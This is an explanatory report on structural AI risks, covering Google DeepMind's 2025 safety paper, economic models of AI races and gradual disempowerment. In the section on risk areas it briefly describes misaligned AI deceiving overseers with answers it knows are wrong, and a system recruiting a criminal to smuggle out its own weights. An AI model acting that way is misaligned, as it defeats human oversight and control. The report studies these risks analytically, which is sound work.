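# Structural AI risks and Google's policy positions

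## What did Google DeepMind's 2025 paper say about structural risks, and why did it leave them out?

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented. For example, every AI company might shorten its safety tests because it expects its rivals to do so. A single company that kept its tests long would fall behind, and the danger would stay much the same. Researchers distinguish these risks from more familiar ones, in which a criminal uses an AI system as a weapon or a system behaves in ways its makers never wanted. A company can train a model to refuse a criminal's request, but it cannot end a race with its competitors without rules or agreements that bind them too.

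Alphabet is an American holding company whose main business is Google. Google runs its search engine, the Chrome browser, YouTube and the Android operating system, and earns most of its revenue from advertising. It formed its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. The laboratory builds the Gemini models, which Google puts into its products and sells to other firms. Alphabet therefore studies how advanced AI might go wrong while also competing to build it and arguing before courts and legislatures about the rules that should apply.

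In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a 145-page paper on its approach to preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. AGI loosely means AI that matches people at most mental work. The paper focuses on systems at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. It names structural risks as one of four areas of risk but excludes them from its scope.

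### The four areas

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper groups harms into the same area if similar precautions would prevent them. The areas therefore depend on factors such as who, if anyone, has bad intent, rather than on whether the result is a cyberattack or a power cut.

Misuse occurs when a user deliberately has an AI system cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker enlists one to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper's example is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it knows they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include information buried in the model or in its training process. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without knowing that its output will do so. For example, an AI agent running a power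 grid might overload a transmission line and cause an outage because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

The paper's summary defines structural risks but gives no example. It describes them as harms from "multi-agent dynamics", involving several people, organisations or AI systems, that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not by itself have prevented. A diagram beside the definitions lists the main driver of each risk area: a hostile user for misuse, a hostile AI for misalignment, the complexity of the real world for mistakes, and "Incentives, culture, etc." for structural risks. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory's public announcement, mentions structural risks once in its text and does not explain the term.

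Shah and colleagues warn that the four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), which would be both misalignment and misuse.

In a footnote, Shah and colleagues classify most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment" as structural risks. The term means making many AI systems serve many people whose aims differ, a problem that Andrew Critch and David Krueger distinguished in 2020 from making one system serve one person. If every AI system faithfully obeyed its owner but the owners' aims conflicted, no system would be misaligned by DeepMind's definition, however bad the results.

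Some researchers had treated this as part of the alignment problem, as the footnote acknowledges. Critch (2023) complained in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of society-scale risks written with Stuart Russell, that most papers on existential risk had looked at the misalignment of a single advanced system, which is only one source of the danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same criticism of AI safety work in general, and adds that a growing number of proposals for safer AI rely on several systems interacting. The footnote therefore excludes an active research problem from the paper's scope, along with the political ones.

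### Where the idea came from

Allan Dafoe, one of the paper's thirty authors, had written about structural risk with Remco Zwetsloot six years earlier, while directing the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticized the common practice of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both labels focus attention on the last step of a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system went wrong, and that policy then focuses there too. They compared the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

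They distinguished the perspectives by asking whether changing one agent would reduce the danger, for example by removing a malicious user's access or making an engineer more careful. They held that in many situations this would hardly help. Shah and colleagues' definition uses recognisably the same test, but also considers changes to AI systems.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that AI and the situations in which people make decisions can affect each other. For example, if AI helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. A nuclear war could follow even if no AI system fought, malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands. They also suggested that AI might produce monopolistic markets, if increasing returns to scale favour big companies, and that it might displace workers or erode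 privacy.

The situation can also shape the AI. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake under pressures that better sensors would not have removed: they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

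The Uber case shows how the treatment of structural risk changed between 2019 and 2025. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a *perspective*, a way of looking for the causes of any risk, including accidents and misuse. Shah and colleagues made structural risk one of four areas. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an earlier online post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, says that one may define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries will be vague. Making structural risk a separate area also makes it easier to set aside, whereas it would be odd to set aside the incentives behind all four areas.

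Other taxonomies classify structural risks differently, and none is standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a category for systemic risks, but treats race dynamics as an amplifier that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from earlier frameworks, has separate entries for competitive dynamics, the centralisation of power, governance failure and multi-agent risks.

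### Which risks the authors name

The chapter on risk areas covers structural risks in about a page and defines them differently from the summary. It describes them as harms that no human or AI intends, and whose cause extends over such a long time that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract it. Citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the chapter attributes these harms to the way society is organised, complex interactions, and individual human tendencies.

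Then come eight examples, which the authors say may or may not amount to severe harm:

- **For individuals:** AI entertainment and companions may distract people from more genuine pursuits and relationships. AI that does more of people's work may undermine their sense of achievement. A flood of AI-generated information may leave them unsure what to trust.
- **For societies:** AI systems may take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, with a gradual loss of human control. Misinformation and growing inequality may strain democracies, while AI makes surveillance easier and dictatorships more stable. Reliance on one AI assistant for moral decisions may lock in a society's values. AI systems might be conscious, which would raise the question of how to treat them.
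- **For the world:** AI may upset the balance between attack and defence, for instance by making deniable attacks easier.

The list fits neither definition well. A dictator who uses AI to watch his subjects intends to do so. If an AI system turned out to be conscious and its owner mistreated it, the owner could stop. A chain reaction among automated trading systems that wrecked a market in minutes would meet the summary's definition but not the chapter's, because nobody would have had plenty of time. The examples look like the risks left over after misuse, misalignment and mistakes. The summary's definition is more precise and closer to the 2019 article, and is the better one for judging a company's conduct.

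The paper classifies gradual disempowerment as a structural risk. The term refers to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work and participation these depend on. Besides including the item about political and economic responsibilities, the paper names gradual disempowerment in an earlier chapter on which risks its approach covers. That chapter divides the "loss of control" discussed in the International AI Safety Report into three categories. It is misuse if a person deliberately lets a system escape control, and misalignment if the system escapes against its makers' wishes. The chapter calls passive loss of control, or gradual disempowerment, a structural risk that needs its own approach, and sets it out of scope.

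Race dynamics are not among the paper's eight examples of structural risks. The term means competitive pressure that leads developers or states to spend less time or effort on safety than they would if their rivals also spent more. The summary mentions a potential "race to the bottom on safety", but only as a reason for agreeing on shared standards. Under the heading "Governance", the introduction explains that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much. It sets the issue aside because addressing it requires wider engagement by society. Neither passage calls racing a structural risk, so readers who classify it as one are applying the paper's definition themselves.

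There are good grounds for treating racing between AI developers as a structural risk. A danger that persists when one developer shows restraint very nearly fits the summary's definition of structural risk, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe put competition at the centre of the idea. Still, classing racing as structural is an inference, and it makes little difference to Google's record, since Google DeepMind excluded racing either way.

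The paper discusses concentration of power, meaning control over AI by a few companies, states or people, in several separate places. Under misuse, it says that automation could let a bad actor act without other people's help. Its examples of structural risks include inequality and dictatorship but not market power, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe had named monopolistic markets in 2019. Even in a paper from a Google laboratory, that omission is weak evidence of anything, because the list was offered only as some examples.

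### The reasons for the exclusion

Google DeepMind gives two main reasons for leaving structural risks out of its 2025 paper. They are a much bigger category, and each risk often needs its own approach. They are also much harder for an AI developer to address, because they often need new norms or institutions "to shape powerful dynamics in the world". The paper's longer discussion adds that deciding what would count as a solution may take a broad political debate, and that a single technical fix for all or most of these problems is unlikely.

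"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" also leaves AI mistakes out of scope. It judges severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. It still suggests using more capable systems, keeping AI away from decisions with extreme stakes, checking each action automatically, and deploying in stages. It offers no such list for structural risks, and it does not claim that severe harm from them is unlikely. Its limitations section calls technical work only half of the picture and governance "equally if not more important". The exclusion therefore does not show that Google DeepMind considers structural risks small.

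Google DeepMind still expects much of the technical work to help with structural risks, because techniques that can align a model to an arbitrary target allow governments to regulate models "to fuzzy specifications". For example, a law might forbid AI systems to manipulate voters. Nobody can write out in code everything that counts as manipulation, but with good alignment methods a developer could train a model to follow the law as a reasonable person would understand it. The legislature could then pass the law knowing that developers could comply. But this helps only once somebody has agreed on the rule and has the power to enforce it against every developer, and in a structural problem that agreement and power are usually missing.

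### Does the exclusion hold up?

Leaving structural risks out is easy to defend as a decision about one paper. The paper's title describes a technical approach, and Samuel Albanie, a co-author, described its aim as a technical research agenda for some of the severe risks in episode 45 (2025) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Machine learning specialists have no special expertise in treaties, and a chapter of political science by non-experts would not have improved the paper.

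The most detailed published review, *On Google's Safety Plan* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, takes this side. Mowshowitz praised the authors for laying out the entire problem and saying which parts they would work on. He wrote that there are some problems Google can only identify, because "Google doesn't get to Do Governance". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival laboratory Anthropic, also responded favorably in issue 407 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He summarized structural risks as "Conflicting incentives" and commended Google DeepMind's honesty about misalignment, but did not comment on the exclusion.

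Mowshowitz called the paper's categories a taxonomy of fault: misuse is the user's fault, misalignment and mistakes are the AI's, and structural risks are nobody's. Shah had earlier described the word "structural" in much the same way. In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he wrote that it suggests a problem in which no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the "accidents" of its 737 MAX airliner. Mowshowitz worries that fault is a poor guide to prevention. His example is a person who defers to an AI adviser a little more each year until little of the person's own judgement is left. Nobody misused anything, the system did as it should, and only one human is involved, so the case fits poorly, if at all, in a category about interactions among many people. Shah and his co-authors do not appear to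 have replied to this criticism, or to have defended the exclusion of structural risks beyond what the paper says.

A more serious problem is the claim that structural risks are harder for "an AI developer" to address. This is plainly true if the developer is a research team choosing which experiments to run, but much less obvious if the developer is Google. Dafoe's handbook chapter *AI Governance* (2022) defined the field as the norms and institutions that shape how AI is built and deployed, together with efforts to make it go well. By that definition, a risk that needs new norms or institutions is a governance problem, and large companies regularly take part in governance by lobbying, answering consultations, fighting lawsuits and helping to write industry standards. Dragan and colleagues describe some of this. They mention dialogue with policymakers around the world and work through an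 industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and they say a coordinated international approach to governance is critical. Mowshowitz is right that Google cannot govern, but it can strengthen or weaken the institutions that do.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had started from the same premise but reached the opposite practical conclusion. They wrote that new norms and institutions need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish whoever crosses them. Because this is so difficult, they urged people to begin at once, while times were relatively calm. The 2025 paper treats the same difficulty as a reason to leave the subject to others. The two positions are compatible if someone else, inside or outside Alphabet, takes up the work, but the paper does not assign it to anyone.

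Timing makes the deferral harder to justify. The longer definition assumes plenty of time to counteract a structural harm, yet the paper also calls it plausible that automated research will set off a feedback loop that leaves "very little calendar time" in which to react. The paper generally postpones a risk on the assumption that AI capabilities will grow without sudden jumps, so researchers will see the danger coming and can design a remedy then. That may work for a technical remedy that a laboratory can build quickly. Setting up a regulator or negotiating a treaty takes years even when everyone sees the need, and competition between the parties often delays it.

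Leaving out structural risks also affects the areas the paper does cover. DeepMind concedes that if one developer guards its models against misuse and others do not, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. The value of DeepMind's safeguards therefore depends partly on whether its competitors adopt similar ones, which is a question of governance. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) makes the related point that people worry about a society depending too heavily on a powerful and possibly misaligned AI system, but pay less attention to the chain of events that leads to that dependence.

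Google DeepMind could not justify excluding structural risks by citing a lack of evidence, because its 2025 paper argues that one cannot wait to observe severe harm before addressing it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools through which AI agents act on other software, uses the same four areas of risk and calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical", with none yet realised. That judgement concerns agents deployed at scale as imperfect substitutes for human operators, not commercial pressure on the people who build AI. The 2018 Uber crash had already shown that such pressure can contribute to a death.

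The paper takes some positions on governance. Its introduction warns that premature regulation can often backfire, and cites the deregulation of American airlines as a success that brought economic benefits without harming safety. It still argues that severe harms need a precautionary approach. Google's leaders also differed in public. Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and a co-author of the paper, insisted that AGI "can and should be regulated", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told the AI summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to the same report.

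### How to judge a policy position

Remarks like these show what individuals think, and the paper shows what a research team chose to study. Neither is a policy position, which in this report means what a company, in its own name, asks a government, court or regulator to do or not to do. Policy positions are the better evidence on structural risks because the paper leaves those risks to norms and institutions, which companies try to influence through their policy positions.

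A policy position *addresses* a structural risk if the company names the risk or its cause and supports a measure against it. It *works against* efforts to address the risk if the company opposes such a measure or strengthens the cause. Otherwise it is *silent*.

Motive is not part of the test. A company may oppose a measure for sound commercial or legal reasons, or because it expects the measure to fail, but its opposition still works against the effort if the measure would have reduced the risk. That condition needs its own evidence in each case. General statements of goodwill count for little. Dragan and colleagues call international coordination critical, but they name no structural risk and back no particular measure, so the same sentence in a submission to a regulator would count as neither support nor opposition.

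The test also has to be applied to each risk separately. Splitting up a dominant AI company might spread power more widely but also add another competitor to a race, so a company that fought the split would work against efforts to limit the concentration of power but might ease race dynamics.

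## How does competition between AI developers reduce safety?

Competition reduces safety when precautions slow developers down and finishing first is very valuable. Each developer then has a reason to cut precautions, and its rivals have a reason to do the same in response. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this argument into a short mathematical model, and much of the later theory builds on it.

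### A race between two developers

In the model, several developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow development, a developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that no disaster follows, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every developer.

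A developer values building the AI safely itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival building the AI safely at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much worse it is to lose to a rival than to win. A developer with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI so long as it is safe, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two developers know each other's capability and that one leads by 0.2. The follower can overtake only by setting its safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, the follower can win with a level of almost s − 0.2, and that is also what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's system is safe times the value of a rival's safe win. The follower is indifferent when

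s − 0.2 = s × (1 − e), which gives s = 0.2 ÷ e.

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions, the follower would gain by overtaking it, and if the leader took fewer, it would run a needless risk. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the algebra.

Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 and reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower's expected payoff is about 0.2 whether it wins with a safety level just under 0.2 or lets the leader win and receives half of 0.4.

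Both developers end up with reduced safety even though both consider disaster the worst outcome. If they start at complete safety, the follower takes the lead by lowering its safety to just under 0.8. The leader then reduces its own safety slightly to regain first place, the follower responds with another small reduction, and this continues until overtaking is no longer worth the risk.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. In the model, each added unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit, and nobody has measured either quantity at a real company. Only the direction of the results applies to real companies, where a small lead and a strong dislike of losing both reduce safety.

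### More developers and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also let capabilities vary at random between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the danger falls. They then compared three situations: developers know no one's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which adding developers raises the risk of disaster if they know nobody's capability, including their own, or if they know everyone's. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and each developer considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). Going from two developers to five then raises the risk from 75% to 90% if they know no one's capability, and from 83% to 92% if they know everyone's. When each developer knows only its own capability, adding developers can reduce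 the risk. Only weak developers take risks in this case, and they are less likely to win in a larger field if capability matters enough.

A less intuitive finding is that competition is always safest when developers know nobody's capability, not even their own, because a developer that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Whether it is worse for them to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

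That result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, instead modeled a contest in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. Rivals who see each other's capability may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the relaxing effect is stronger, making public knowledge of capabilities less dangerous than private knowledge, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

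### Can self-interest slow a race?

In the 2013 model, each developer makes a single decision, whereas real developers watch each other for years and can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

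The firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm that pulls ahead risks its own future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint can be stable, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects the other to do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore gives a reason for hope that the 2013 model doesn't, because firms that care only about profit may slow down without a government forcing them.

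To sustain mutual restraint, firms must recognise the risk and be able to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can keep a new model secret for a while, since it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. A one-shot model cannot capture this harm from secrecy because it gives rivals no chance to react. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When these firms cannot monitor each other well, each waits for the other to give up first.

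Firms with those preferences are not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay, also disputes that common description. The distinction matters for policy because an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties, whereas firms that would stop if others did mainly need assurance that the others will stop.

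*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, is more pessimistic. It finds that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

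### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the difference between one careful developer and a rule for all. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three laboratories each put half of their computing power into making models more capable, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set that share for all three to maximise their joint value would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

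Competing laboratories need a larger safety benefit to justify a delay than they would under a common rule. Another month gives safety research more time, and under a common rule the only drawback is a later payoff. A laboratory in a race has two more reasons not to wait. In a race among three, it bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so it undervalues the delay, and waiting gives its rivals a better chance at commercial leadership. In Gan's notation, the reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay rises from r to Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of laboratories, κ is how strongly early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 8.3%, which is 33 times as high.

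If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of commercial competition to make the laboratories choose the 50% share, so the model cannot prove that competition sets the pace today. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25%, a common rule would still lower it to about 4%, but commercial competition would explain much less of the gap.

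Unilateral restraint can also reduce risk in the 2013 model, though the paper does not include this case. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a leader that could bind itself to complete safety would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to about 20%, because the follower would need to lower its safety level only to just under 0.8 to win. But the leader would then lose the race, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.2 to zero. UChicago Harris reports a more encouraging result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a credible promise to go slowly leads rivals to slow down too and can leave everyone better off. According to Gan, how rivals respond to a small step depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up.

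One company's restraint probably helps, but less than a rule that binds every developer, and it puts that company at a competitive disadvantage. Racing therefore fits the idea of a structural risk, though a single developer's choices still matter.

### Customers, leads and foreign rivals

Armstrong and colleagues left out customers, courts and regulators, all of which can reward caution. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom even though they too gain from reaching the market early. They answered that regulation, liability and customers penalize drug companies for unsafe products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives much the same explanation and adds insurers.

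Askell and colleagues thought the same incentives exist in AI but are weaker. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may misjudge it too. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product. A company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a poor deterrent to catastrophe.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes a stronger but still limited case for markets. The paper models one company supplying a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit, because making fewer costly errors gives each an advantage over its rivals. The supplier may spend too little, because it captures only part of the benefit. Google is in the supplier's position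 when it sells access to Gemini. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad legal advice, explicitly excludes catastrophes, and in its main version has a single supplier. It is good evidence that competition does not always harm safety, but it provides little evidence about a race between developers.

Being first may also be worth less than the racing models assume. A later entrant can copy the pioneer's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh the pioneer's, and they say their own analysis covers pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

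A large lead makes AI safer only if the leading developer uses it for safety work. In the 2013 model the leader always does, because the model includes no other use for a lead. A real company might use a year's lead to release more products or to get further ahead, and then the formula would overstate the safety benefit of a large lead.

A harder objection concerns other countries. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that superintelligence will bring decisive economic and military power and that China is still a contender. If he is right, slowing American developers might help a rival whose victory Americans fear more. Google has made a related argument in court. The 2013 formula gives this argument some support. At an enmity of 1, a slowdown at home that halves a lead of 0.2 over a foreign rival lowers the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.1. *Safety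 Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, also finds conditions in which a lagging country uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

The objection is strongest against a slowdown in only one country. *Against racing to AGI* replies that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits expected from racing at much lower risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, because the risk of an uncontrolled system can outweigh the benefit of winning. Neither approach works if one side cannot check what the other is doing.

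### Evidence from people and companies

Theory shows how competitive pressure could reduce safety, but there is still little experimental evidence that it does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game where a safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

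The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their behaviour. When Fernández Domingos and Han reanalysed decisions by 338 participants, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The first pattern held up across their statistical models, but the second was weaker and could easily have been chance in one of the two full models. Each player risked only a private loss, so the game did not test how people behave when their haste endangers everyone.

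Most of the evidence about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, concerns their incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, so competition has not removed all restraint. However, there is limited evidence that these measures work in the long run.

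*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that AI firms are largely putting off dealing with catastrophic risks until they arrive, and blames competition for a race to the bottom. It cites a May 2025 CNBC article about Meta, Google and OpenAI in which experts said that Silicon Valley was putting products before safety. Those comments are outside opinion about priorities and do not establish that a particular company dropped a particular test because of a rival.

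On 29 September 2026, Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Gan, the accord commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but has no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. Competition may explain why they left speed out, but that is an inference. They may instead have disagreed about the need for a limit or feared antitrust law.

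Fudenberg and Koh list Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the AI leaders who in September 2026 supported calls for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development. UChicago Harris suggests that companies ask for rules while spending billions to compete because common rules would relieve the competitive pressure on each of them. That is plausible, but critics offer another motive, that regulation may protect established firms from newcomers. Public statements also don't show that competition changed a safety decision at Google, which would take the kind of record that investigators assembled after the Uber crash.

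### Policies that would weaken a race

Common binding standards are the most direct remedy, because a developer that meets them does not fall behind rivals that must meet them too. But requiring more safety spending may not be enough. When Gan raised every laboratory's safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power but did not limit speed, the laboratories raced faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on research as well, it fell to 4%. Askell and colleagues also pointed out that AI companies can often move abroad, which weakens national standards.

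Developers or states could also agree to slow down if each can verify what the others do. Gan notes that a party still gains by secretly speeding up when everyone else complies. Inspectors would therefore need to see models inside the laboratory, since checks on released products would come too late. Agreements between competitors may raise antitrust problems, but Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. They list five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates when others do not, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats.

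Liability makes a developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others, so it has less to gain from rushing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets. Insurers would require minimum precautions in advance. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers could jointly own such an insurer and use it to police each other.

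Finally, governments and companies can lower the stakes of losing. In the two-developer example, halving enmity cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 60% without any rule about safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects, though merging would also concentrate control of AI. Gan found that if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign rivals.

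## How could people lose influence to AI without any system disobeying?

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system worked, unlike the races described so far, which end in disaster when a hurried developer builds a system that fails. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI plotting against them, because companies, governments and audiences would keep finding AI cheaper or better than the people it replaces. Google DeepMind classed this as a structural risk in its 2025 paper and left it out of scope. A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at a leading machine learning conference later that year.

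### Why societies serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, although nothing inherent makes them do so. People steer these systems partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems can't run without them. A company must pay workers, who then have money to spend as customers, and a government that ruins its people loses its taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

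AI could weaken people's influence both as workers and as customers. An employer that can replace its staff with software has little reason to fear a strike, and people without wages can't buy much.

Labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so people provide most of the economy's work and demand. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI may be able to do the new tasks too. A firm that kept a person in charge of every decision would then lose business to faster rivals. Automation can also happen sooner because people expect it. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers more reason to automate. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while people still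 do the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so high wages would not show that the danger had passed.

**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to keep them alive and spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep an idea in circulation even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot posted conversations with "Sydney", its volatile and sometimes hostile persona. The posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

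Governments need taxpayers, officials and security forces. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats the population they come from risks a coup. With surveillance systems and autonomous weapons, a ruler would need the cooperation of fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so can pay less attention to their citizens.

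Industries can influence the governments that are meant to correct them through regulation. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to sway legislators and public attitudes. If AI made companies richer and less dependent on people, they could use the money to win laws and public support for further automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even grow richer but direct a shrinking share of what society does. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, but it requires much stronger assumptions, because people would have to lose their property and public support as well as their wages.

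### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, mostly company profits, at 15%. AI then doubles the country's output, while wages fall from 60% of output to 10%. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
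| Tax on income from capital | 60 | 270 |
| Total revenue | 240 | 330 |
| Wage taxes as a share of revenue | 75% | 18% |

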